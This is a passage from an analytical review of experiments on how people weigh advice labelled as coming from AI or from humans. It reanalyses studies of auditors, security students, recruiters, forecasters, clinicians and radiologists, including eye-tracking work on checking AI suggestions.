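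A more favorable interpretation is that the managers were responding sensibly to missing information. According to the memo, the pandemic had made historical data a poor guide to future driving, and a manager might reasonably have feared that an AI would rely too heavily on past data. The list of current trends addressed that fear. Human specialists would be expected to know about the pandemic, so the list would matter less when the advice came from them. Managers who saw the brief memo may therefore have used the label to judge whether the advice accounted for current trends, while those who saw the detailed memo didn't need to. Even so, this explanation doesn't require any of the managers to have verified the reasons.

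A better test would put a serious flaw in some of the detailed memos. If managers were checking the evidence, detail should make them rely more on sound evidence and less on flawed evidence. If length only reassured them, detail would make them rely more on both.

### When the specialist uses AI

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) varied how heavily the adviser, always a human specialist, relied on AI. Highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands assessed a client's discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value. The client's rate was aggressive, meaning that it made the accounts look better, and the specialist always pointed this out.

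Before the task, the auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. They tended to rank analytical thinking among their strengths, and IT and advanced data analysis among their weaknesses. Those who had written about a weakness gave less weight to the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought less of the advice and of the specialist's competence, even though the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Those who had written about a strength did not show this discount.

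*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes a second experiment that added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about a strength gave AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did. *Coping with changing skill requirements*, an earlier version of the research, reports that auditors thought less of a specialist who relied more on AI, unless the auditors had first affirmed their own skills.

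Peecher and colleagues interpret the discount as self-protection. In their account, audit firms keep stressing digital skills that many experienced auditors feel they lack, and these auditors cope by dismissing AI-based advice. Whether or not they are right, writing about one's own strengths gives an auditor no information about the quality of a specialist's advice. A discount that depends on whether auditors did this exercise can't be only a response to errors in the advice or to what auditors know about AI's accuracy.

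The exercise might have helped auditors read the advice with a more open mind, or it might just have made them more agreeable. These experiments can't distinguish the two, because the advice was always good and relying on it more was always an improvement. Discounting the advice made the auditors less skeptical of their client and more willing to accept an aggressive estimate.

Other work suggests that "AI" is too broad a label to have one effect on auditors. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) describes experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford in which auditors and people with business training valued a patent with advice from an algorithm. Both groups relied more on an algorithm they believed kept learning from new data than on a fixed one, especially when the value was very uncertain. This suggests that the size of the label discount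 could depend on how a firm describes its system, although the experiments didn't measure that discount because they had no human adviser for comparison.

Auditors may also discount evidence from an AI more after they have seen it fail, as Gaube and colleagues suspected of physicians. In *"Alexa, audit loan grades!"*, a paper Commerford presented in 2021, auditors who had observed an error discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human specialist. Making the AI seem more human reduced the discount.

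## Right and wrong advice under different labels outside medicine

The auditors always received sound evidence. Other experiments have put human and AI labels on both right and wrong material. Their participants were security students, members of the public and recruiters, and each group responded differently.

### Students rating security threats

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre publishes reports that rate how likely attackers are to exploit software flaws, which helps organizations decide how urgently to fix them. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these reports to 57 master's students in computer science to see how trainees respond to recommendations about such flaws.

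The students could check the recommendations because, the day before, they had attended three hours of lectures and learned to use the centre's scoring sheet. The sheet has ten questions about a flaw, such as whether working attack code is available, and the total score translates into low, medium or high risk.

Each report came with a recommended risk level of medium or high. The stated source was either "A. Milliband", a senior analyst with over 15 years of experience, or "HackHunter", an established machine learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. Half the recommendations matched the centre's own rating, and in the rest the researchers had swapped medium and high. Every student saw both matching and swapped recommendations under each label.

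Labeling a recommendation as AI raised students' disagreement with it by about 15 percentage points (log odds ratio 0.65, p = 0.001). Disagreement was also about 8 points higher when the recommendation contradicted the official rating, but this difference was not statistically significant (log odds ratio 0.35, p = 0.071).

The students may have responded to the advice's correctness just as strongly as to its label. The two coefficients differ by 0.30, and each has a standard error of 0.195, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.28 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.84.

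Either way, they weren't good at spotting wrong recommendations. A gap of 8 points corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, and even the top of its confidence interval, about 17 points, is far below the radiologists' 41 points. But the task may have been harder, because the researchers chose flaws that the centre had moved from medium to high risk as new information arrived, so either rating was often defensible.

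Students with some security experience disagreed with recommendations less often (−0.71, p = 0.003), and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that this depended on whether the recommendation was right. Experience seems to have made students more accepting of recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. However, the p-value is probably too small, because the analysis appears to treat all 456 answers as independent, while experience varied only among 57 people. Experience with machine learning made no detectable difference.

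A more serious problem is that, in the published plan for one of the two groups of students, every recommendation labeled as AI was "high" and every one labeled as human was "medium". A student who thought most of the flaws deserved a medium rating would have disagreed with the AI more often, whatever they thought of AI. If the other group received the opposite pairing, this would partly cancel out, but the analysis doesn't adjust for the recommended level.

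The same plan makes it hard to tell whether the discount depended on whether the advice was right. In that group, wrong AI recommendations always came with medium-risk reports and wrong human ones always came with high-risk reports. An interaction between label and correctness would therefore look the same as an effect of the report's true risk. The researchers don't report this interaction for either group.

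The students also rated how biased the information looked, on a five-point scale. The label made almost no difference to these ratings (0.005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.14), and an equivalence test confirmed that the ratings were similar across labels. The 0.005 estimate holds disagreement constant. Students rated recommendations they disagreed with as 0.58 points more biased, and they disagreed more with the AI, so the label's total effect was probably closer to 0.09 points, which is still small.

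The label changed the students' decisions but not their ratings, which is the reverse of the radiologists' pattern. But the two groups rated different things. The radiologists rated usefulness and trust, among other things, and a student can think an algorithm's answer is wrong without thinking it is biased.

These results provide little evidence about security experts. The participants were trainees whose experience came mostly from university courses, and their reward was a bonus worth less than 2% of a course grade. Each student also saw both labels, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and call for experiments with professionals.

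### Sound and fallacious comments

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on news comments, the AI label lowered ratings only when the reasoning was bad. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. In one fallacious comment, the writer argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Others contained false dilemmas, hasty generalizations or appeals to what most people believe.

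Two of the labels described a mixture of human and AI work. The average ratings were:

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

In the two-factor equation, with the human label as the baseline, c is +0.04 and d is −0.86. The AI label therefore made almost no difference to sound comments but took 0.82 points off fallacious ones. This closely matches the pattern expected from a selective discount, and the interaction is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

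But the AI label doesn't seem to have made people more critical than they would have been without a label. People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments 0.13 points lower than people who saw the AI label did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.518). The human label, by contrast, raised the rating of fallacious comments by 0.95 points compared with no label.

People seem to have stopped noticing or penalizing bad reasoning when it had a human label. Ratings of sound comments didn't rise, though at about 3.8 out of 5 they had room to, which suggests that the label didn't simply make people more generous. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people find a human label reassuring, so they rely on it and read less carefully, as the heuristic-systematic model predicts.

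The reading times offer some support. The two groups whose label put the human first took 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, while the other three groups took 28 minutes and 17 seconds (p < 0.01). The difference is 6 seconds per comment if it came entirely from reading the 32 comments. The researchers report only these combined averages, so it's unclear whether people took longer with an AI label than with none. Someone who finds a flaw may also spend extra time deciding how much it matters, so the longer times could be a result of noticing the fallacies rather than the cause.

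People may also have read the human comments just as carefully but more charitably. Readers often fill in the missing steps of an argument when they assume the writer meant something sensible. A sound comment has fewer gaps to fill, so charitable reading would help fallacious comments most. Participants were about equally confident in their judgments under all four labels, which fits either explanation.

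When the label credited both a human and an AI, people apparently cared about whose idea the comment was. "Human with AI assistance" had nearly the same effect as "human", and "AI with human assistance" nearly the same effect as "AI", so reversing the roles changed the rating of a fallacy by 0.78 points. When the researchers asked how the comments had been written, participants tended to describe the first kind as human ideas polished by an AI and the second as AI ideas refined by a human.

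These participants weren't reading as they normally would, because the instructions told them that the study concerned errors in reasoning. Half the comments contained an error, which is probably a higher share than most people see online. This might explain why the group without a label was so critical, but it makes it more surprising that a human label could make participants so much less critical. The effect is large for a single line of text, so an independent replication would be valuable.

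The comments also weren't advice, and participants had no decision to make. They were members of the public judging everyday arguments without specialist knowledge. A radiologist who has examined thousands of X-rays may depend less on the label to decide how closely to look.

### Recruiters and the unsuitable candidate

Recruiters showed the opposite interaction. They were worse at telling right advice from wrong when it came from an algorithm. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 people in France who took part in hiring to compare two résumés for a human resources manager job. One résumé matched the job description exactly and the other was significantly less suitable. About half the participants had at least three years' experience of selecting staff.

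Some recruiters received no recommendation. The others read a recommendation for one of the two candidates, attributed to either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm called HR Predict. Some of these recruiters saw the suitable candidate recommended, and others saw the unsuitable one recommended. Each recruiter then rated both candidates and chose between them.

Recruiters trusted the human more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale (p < 0.001). Yet when the recommendation was wrong, 55.4% followed it if it came from the algorithm and only 40% if it came from the human (p = 0.01). Without any recommendation, about 36% chose the unsuitable candidate. Wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points when it came from the algorithm, but by only about 4 when it came from the human.

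The published percentages and group sizes also reveal how often recruiters followed right recommendations:

| Source | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Content sensitivity | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency head | 74% | 40% | 34 points | 0.90 |
| Algorithm | 68% | 55% | 13 points | 0.34 |

Overall, recruiters followed the algorithm about as often as the human (62% and 57%), but they distinguished much less between its right and wrong advice. Their content sensitivity was 21 points lower with the algorithm (95% confidence interval about 5 to 37). This pattern would be expected if an AI label makes people stop checking, and it shows that an expert can trust an AI less and also be less careful with it.

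Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux report a nonsignificant interaction between source and correctness (0.38, standard error 0.234), which seems to contradict this. But their outcome was how much higher each recruiter rated the suitable candidate than the unsuitable one. Right advice raises that score and wrong advice lowers it, so the interaction tests whether one source had more influence than the other. A difference in content sensitivity instead appears as better choices on average with one source. That difference was significant, with 67% of recruiters advised by the human choosing the suitable candidate, compared with 56% of those advised by the algorithm (p = 0.008).

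Wrong advice lowered recruiters' trust ratings by 0.13 points for the algorithm and about 0.21 for the human, but neither drop was clearly distinguishable from zero. A researcher with only these ratings would have concluded that recruiters were wary of algorithms and missed that the algorithm misled them more than the human did.

The source label may not explain all of this, because the two recommendations also differed in other ways. The agency head's opinion appeared as excerpts from phone conversations, while HR Predict ranked candidates by how well they matched the job. Recruiters could perhaps notice that the agency head's remarks didn't fit the résumés, whereas a match score offers less to check. The company had also used the agency head several times before, while HR Predict came from a startup.

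All the recruiters saw the same two résumés, so the experiment effectively tested one wrong recommendation. More than a third of the recruiters who received no advice made the wrong choice, so the error wasn't easy to catch. Trust in either source didn't differ significantly with recruiters' experience, but the published comparisons don't show whether experience helped them resist bad advice.

### Forecasters who discount everyone

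National security professionals appear in the research on algorithms as an example of experts who resist them. Logg and colleagues report that these professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. But the professionals also gave little weight to advice from people, so they were discounting advice in general, although the paper's abstract makes the result sound like a label discount.

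If experts disliked algorithms in particular, a firm could get them to use a forecast by presenting it as a colleague's or by persuading them that the software was reliable. Neither would help much with experts who also ignore their colleagues' advice.

Holding on to one's own view can be reasonable for someone who knows more than the advisor. The loss of accuracy shows that these professionals took it too far. Suppose a forecaster and an advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If the forecaster gives the advice a weight of *w*, the average squared error of the final forecast, relative to the forecaster's own, is

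w² + (1 − w)²

Giving the advice a weight of 0.5 halves the squared error, while a weight of 0.1 reduces it by only 18%, about a third of the available benefit. The formula doesn't include the advice's label, so ignoring an equally good human loses as much accuracy as ignoring an equally good algorithm.

This reluctance is easier to understand given the questions, which included the probability that North America would impose sanctions on a country in response to cyberattacks, according to a summary of the work by Logg and colleagues. Nobody can look up the answer to such a question, and an expert who sees only a percentage can't check it for obvious mistakes, as a radiologist can check advice against an X-ray. Experts may therefore rely on their own judgment whoever the advisor is.

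Other research on security suggests that how a system is described can matter to professionals. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Whyte in which military professionals and workshop participants responded to a scenario about a cyber conflict. Although the information was the same, they showed algorithm aversion unless they believed humans were involved. Human involvement mattered less to the members of the public who rated news comments, who rated a fallacy little better when it was labeled "AI with human assistance" than when it was labeled "AI".

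Military training might also protect people against following bad advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the United States Military Academy with the general public and reports that the military participants had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when it is wrong. The paper concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies, because reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the other. The recruiters, for example, showed signs of both at once.

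### Ratings and intentions in the general public

Labels may affect what people think of advice more than what they would do with it, but recent studies of the public give mixed support for this. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment on health advice, participants rated the credibility of advice from the human nurse, the AI nurse and ChatGPT at 3.53, 3.13 and 3.21 out of 5, respectively. When they rated whether the patient should follow the advice, on a four-point scale, the averages were 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22, respectively.

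The scales differ, so standard deviations make a fairer comparison. The published confidence intervals imply that attributing the advice to the AI nurse instead of the human one lowered credibility by about 0.37 standard deviations and willingness to recommend following it by about 0.24. The label therefore seems to have affected willingness less than credibility, though Landrum and colleagues report no test of the difference.

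The content of the advice had a more robust effect than the label. Counterintuitive advice scored 0.34 points lower than intuitive advice on credibility and 0.28 points lower on whether to follow it. The second difference is nearly twice the label's effect on the same measure.

The AI label didn't noticeably change how much people penalized counterintuitive advice (p = 0.45 for credibility and 0.94 for following it). They penalized it more when the stakes were higher. Advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely, was rated 0.48 points less credible than advice to seek emergency care, while counterintuitive advice about diet lost only 0.20 points. This caution led people away from good advice, though erring toward the emergency room is understandable.

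Financial advice shows no such gap between ratings and intentions. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) analyze what appears to be the same 285-person experiment as in their paper on advice styles. Compared with no label, labeling the advice as a financial planner's raised ratings of its overall quality and people's willingness to rely on it by nearly the same amount, 0.25 and 0.21 standard deviations.

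By contrast, people did not rate AI-labeled advice significantly differently from unlabeled advice on any of the four more specific judgments, including how clear the advice was and how knowledgeable its source seemed. As with the news comments, they seem to have raised their ratings for a human label rather than lowered them for an AI label.

Kapadia and colleagues suggest in *Trustworthy FinAInce* that an AI label may heighten scrutiny, because differences between writing styles were most visible when people thought an AI had written the advice. The evidence is weak. It comes from descriptive comparisons of small groups, and the formal tests found no interaction between style and label on any outcome (all p > 0.29). All the advice was sound, so the study couldn't test whether the label helps people catch errors. The experiment on fallacies did include errors, and an AI label drew no more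 criticism there than no label.

People may not know how much a label affects them, but Kapadia and colleagues' participants may have judged this correctly in one ranking task. They ranked three pieces of advice side by side. Only 7% reported that the displayed source had influenced their ranking, while 66% mentioned clear reasoning, and the rankings didn't differ significantly between the labeling conditions.

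People's stated preferences can be especially misleading before they have seen any advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. Participants who saw only the dilemma chose a human expert over an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Another group read the columnist's real advice and GPT-4's, both correctly labeled, and found the columnist's more useful 53.2% of the time. With the labels hidden, the figure was 46.3%.

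Only the labels differed between the last two figures, so the gap of about 7 percentage points is the labels' effect. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the question changed from whom people would like to hear from to which advice was more useful. Still, it suggests that much of the aversion people express in surveys may disappear once they have advice to read. It doesn't show that they can tell good moral advice from bad, since there was no agreed right answer to check against.

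None of these studies measured what people did with the advice, and the recruiters' choices show how much people's behavior can differ from what they report.

The table sets out the results of the main experiments. Unless it states otherwise, the label effects compare AI with human labels.

| Study | Sample | Label effect | Content effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | 57 master's students | Disagreement about 15 points higher for AI | Disagreement about 8 points higher for wrong recommendations (not significant) | Not reported |
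| Nahar and colleagues | 505 members of the public | +0.04 for sound comments, −0.82 for fallacious ones | Fallacies rated 0.42 lower with human label, 1.28 lower with AI label | Larger gap with AI label, by 0.86 |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | 694 recruiters | Trust 0.44 lower for AI, but wrong advice followed more (55% against 40%) | Right advice followed more than wrong, by 34 points for human and 13 for AI | Smaller gap for AI, by 21 points |
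| Logg and colleagues | National security professionals | Little weight given to either source | Not varied | Not tested |
| Landrum and colleagues | 1,502 members of the public | Credibility 0.32 to 0.40 lower for AI, following 0.14 to 0.16 lower | Counterintuitive advice 0.34 lower for credibility, 0.28 lower for following | None detected |
| Kapadia and colleagues | 285 members of the public | Planner's label +0.25 SD for quality and +0.21 SD for intended reliance, compared with no label | Planner's style rated above AI's style; correctness not varied | None detected between style and label |
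| Meincke and colleagues | 642 members of the public | Human's advice chosen 7 points more often with labels shown than hidden | Correctness not varied | Not tested |

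## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice, and where they look

Several recent studies gave clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice and attributed all of it to an AI. These studies can show how well clinicians tell right AI advice from wrong, but without a human label for comparison, they can't show whether the same clinicians would have done better with a colleague's advice. For example, a nurse who accepts half of an AI's mistakes might accept half of a doctor's mistakes too. In the two-factor equation, the studies measure b + d, the effect of wrongness under the AI label, but can't separate b from d.

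Some of these studies also recorded where clinicians looked, which is closer to observing the checking itself than ratings or decisions are.

### How much wrong advice clinicians accept

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half the physicians could see only error-free recommendations, while the other half could see a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

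Physicians in the error-free group named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. A broader score that also covered their use of evidence and proposed next steps averaged 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received three sound ones. If its members did as well on those three cases as the error-free group did, they were right in only about 62% of the flawed cases, or 29 percentage points less often. They would then have adopted the flawed diagnosis in at most about 38% of those cases. Some avoided it by not consulting ChatGPT.

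The trial had no group without AI, so the 29 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Both main outcomes were diagnostic scores, which don't measure whether physicians trusted the flawed recommendations less.

Asking people to accept or reject each recommendation gives a more direct measure. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, did this with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each judged an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for 21 fictional patients, of which ten were right and 11 were wrong. They accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. (Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers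 counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Leaving those out gives 87% and 52%.)

Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. They still leaned toward accepting its advice, although more than half of it was wrong. Their main difficulty, however, was telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They made the correct choice 66% of the time, and a person with the same ability to tell them apart (d′) who leaned neither way would have done so about 69% of the time.

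Intensive-care physicians did better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians visited a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, then saw an AI's suggested doses and could revise their own. The earlier experiment that compared an AI's doses with other doctors' doses used the same two drugs.

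The suggestion was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers had invented all the suggestions. They told physicians that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it on new patients.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe suggestions, but that figure also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion. It isn't comparable with the 29%, which leaves those cases out, because physicians also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe suggestions.

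The table puts these results beside those of the radiologists in the first X-ray experiment, whose figures combine the AI and human labels.

| Participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Content sensitivity | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly nurses, written cases | 83.5% | 50% | 33.5 points | 0.97 | −0.49 |
| Intensive-care physicians, simulated ward | 71% | 17% | 54 points | 1.51 | +0.20 |
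| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 90.5% | 49.6% | 41 points | 1.3 | −0.65 |

All three groups responded to the content of the advice. The intensive-care physicians had the highest d′ and were the only group that leaned toward rejection, but their task differed in ways that could explain both. The unsafe doses suggested to them were extreme, whereas the wrong X-ray diagnoses were plausible. The physicians had chosen their own doses first and knew the AI was still unproven. Stopping a "safe" suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake, because their own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

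Physicians rarely changed their minds when the nurse challenged their decisions. After one of the two unsafe suggestions, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk each physician out of their decision. Only two of the 38, both junior, went from stopping the suggestion to accepting it.

Plausible errors can mislead even very experienced specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, experience in the exact task helped a great deal, but even the very experienced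 radiologists rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced ones.

Other specialists seem to rely too little on AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than wrong advice but relied mostly on their own judgment.

### Whether trust follows quality

The nurses and physicians in the pilot study trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. They gave these ratings before learning whether the AI was right, so they must have been reacting to the case or the recommendation.

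The AI's first four recommendations were right and its fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth, although participants had not yet seen the AI fail. Across both sets, 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the fifth recommendation.

Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether individual participants' trust matched their decisions, and the averages don't show that people accepted advice they distrusted. Suppose half the participants find a wrong recommendation convincing and accept it, while the other half distrust and reject it. Average trust will be lower than for a right recommendation, and half the participants will accept the wrong one, but nobody will have acted against their own judgment.

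Low trust can also reflect uncertainty about the patient. Participants trusted the AI about half a point less on cases they considered harder to diagnose. Their trust also differed less between right and wrong recommendations on those cases, which made it a poorer guide to whether the AI was right. Among people with more than ten years' experience, the difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger. These last two findings come from an exploratory analysis with many interactions and few participants.

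Trust was an even worse guide in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Physicians rated an AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, although its output contained no useful information.

### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

In the first of two experiments, Vinas and colleagues asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as less sensitive. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the classification did not predict how well the treatment worked.

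Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because that was the difference between the two recovery rates. There was no detectable relationship between how reliable physicians considered the AI and how closely their treatment decisions followed its classification.

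Following the AI's classification also produced recovery rates that seemed to confirm it. Physicians treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so only about 48% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the "highly sensitive" ones. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

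The second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this complication. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so it had no effect. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

The physicians failed to learn from results. They couldn't have checked the advice against medical knowledge because the disease was invented, so they weren't task experts in the way that a radiologist reading an X-ray is. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an established system can be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar. But the outcomes of 60 patients should have changed the physicians' opinion of the treatment, whatever they thought of the system at the start.

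The AI label may not have caused this pattern. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found it among internet users who weren't explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. Those users weren't physicians, so the comparison isn't a label-swap experiment, but it suggests that people may defer to a classification regardless of its source.

### Where physicians looked in intensive care

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where the 38 physicians in the simulated ward looked, and got usable recordings from 19. They counted fixations, moments when the eyes hold still on one spot. The screen with the AI's advice received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002).

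When a suggestion was unsafe, nearly all of the physicians' extra looking went to the suggestion itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including the patient characteristics that had most influenced the AI and its prediction of how the doses would change the risk of death. These explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe suggestions and 75 with safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after an unsafe suggestion either. Festor and colleagues conclude that physicians showed no outward sign of wanting to find out why the suggestion was unsafe.

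That doesn't mean they rejected it without checking. By the time the suggestion appeared, they had examined the patient, read the chart and settled on their own doses. A physician who has just prescribed a small dose can see that a very large one is wrong without going back to the monitor.

The explanations could hardly have helped physicians tell the safe version of a case from the unsafe one, because the researchers showed the same explanations with both. Nagendran and colleagues also warn that they had too few participants to detect a moderate difference in how much physicians looked at the explanations.

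The safety of the AI's suggestions affected physicians' doses less than their stopping decisions. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. On average, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 mcg/kg per minute after unsafe suggestions and 0.01 after safe ones, while fluid doses changed by 40 ml per hour after unsafe suggestions and 80 after safe ones. However, unsafe suggestions were usually further from what physicians had first prescribed, and physicians did not give significantly different weight to safe and unsafe suggestions.

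A physician may therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose but still move their own prescription toward it. Festor and colleagues report that the physicians most influenced by unsafe suggestions tended to ask for a senior opinion, which might catch the error in a real hospital. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any suggestion and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one.

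Looking more at the AI's screen didn't seem to protect physicians from unsafe advice either. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of fixations and the AI's influence on the dose, whether the suggestion was safe or unsafe. Physicians also didn't look more at the explanations they later rated as more useful.

### Explanations that point back to the X-ray

Clinicians may check AI advice more if its explanation shows them where to look. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* with 56 medical students, residents and senior physicians. Participants judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI's answer, and six of the answers were wrong.

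Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that named the part of the X-ray to inspect and the features to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score of its own.

Even without the card, participants looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often when the answer was wrong. The card increased this further. When the answer was wrong, participants with the card switched between the two an average of 8.5 times per X-ray, compared with 6.0 for those without it, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. The card did not change the share of decision time they spent on the X-ray.

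It is uncertain whether the card improved participants' decisions. Those with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +16 points. Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis.

People can be expected to look at an X-ray more when a card prompts them to. The extra looking when the AI was wrong is more interesting, but it may have happened because those X-rays were harder to read. The AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, and the researchers could adjust for difficulty only with a rough rating of each case.

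Explanations can also persuade people without helping them check the advice, as the long memo may have done for the auditors. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment with non-clinicians in which AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality seemed to make no difference.

### What looking can and can't prove

Han and colleagues also recorded whether participants zoomed in, inspected part of the X-ray more closely or opened the card. Combining these records with the rejection rates shows what happened when the AI was wrong:

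| Response to a wrong AI answer | No card available | Card available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected after a recorded check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Accepted after a recorded check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Accepted without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |

Without the card, about two-thirds of the correct rejections came from people who had taken none of these steps. Some probably guessed, since the question had only two possible answers. Others may have seen at once that the AI was wrong, because an experienced physician can recognize a familiar abnormality in a moment. A quick rejection can therefore come from training or from prejudice.

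Even when participants without the card took one of these steps, they accepted the wrong answer about 40% of the time. A person can look at the right part of an X-ray and miss what is there, or see it and interpret it the way the AI did.

Gaze data are therefore better for ruling out some kinds of checking than for proving that checking happened. Someone who never looks at the X-ray can't have compared it with the advice, but a five-second look could mean either comparison or confusion. Han and colleagues similarly warn that frequent switching can reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface.

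The order of events is also unclear, as it was with the reading times in the news comment experiment. A physician might look longer because they had already noticed something odd.

A stronger test would have physicians judge the same wrong advice under an AI label or a human label while researchers tracked their eyes. If the AI label made physicians check more, they should look more often at the part of the image that reveals the error and reject the advice more often after looking there, while still accepting correct advice.

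### How radiologists treat an AI's opinion at work

Participants in experiments are asked to respond to every piece of advice, but at work a professional can ignore it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching radiologists diagnose lung and breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the AI's result.

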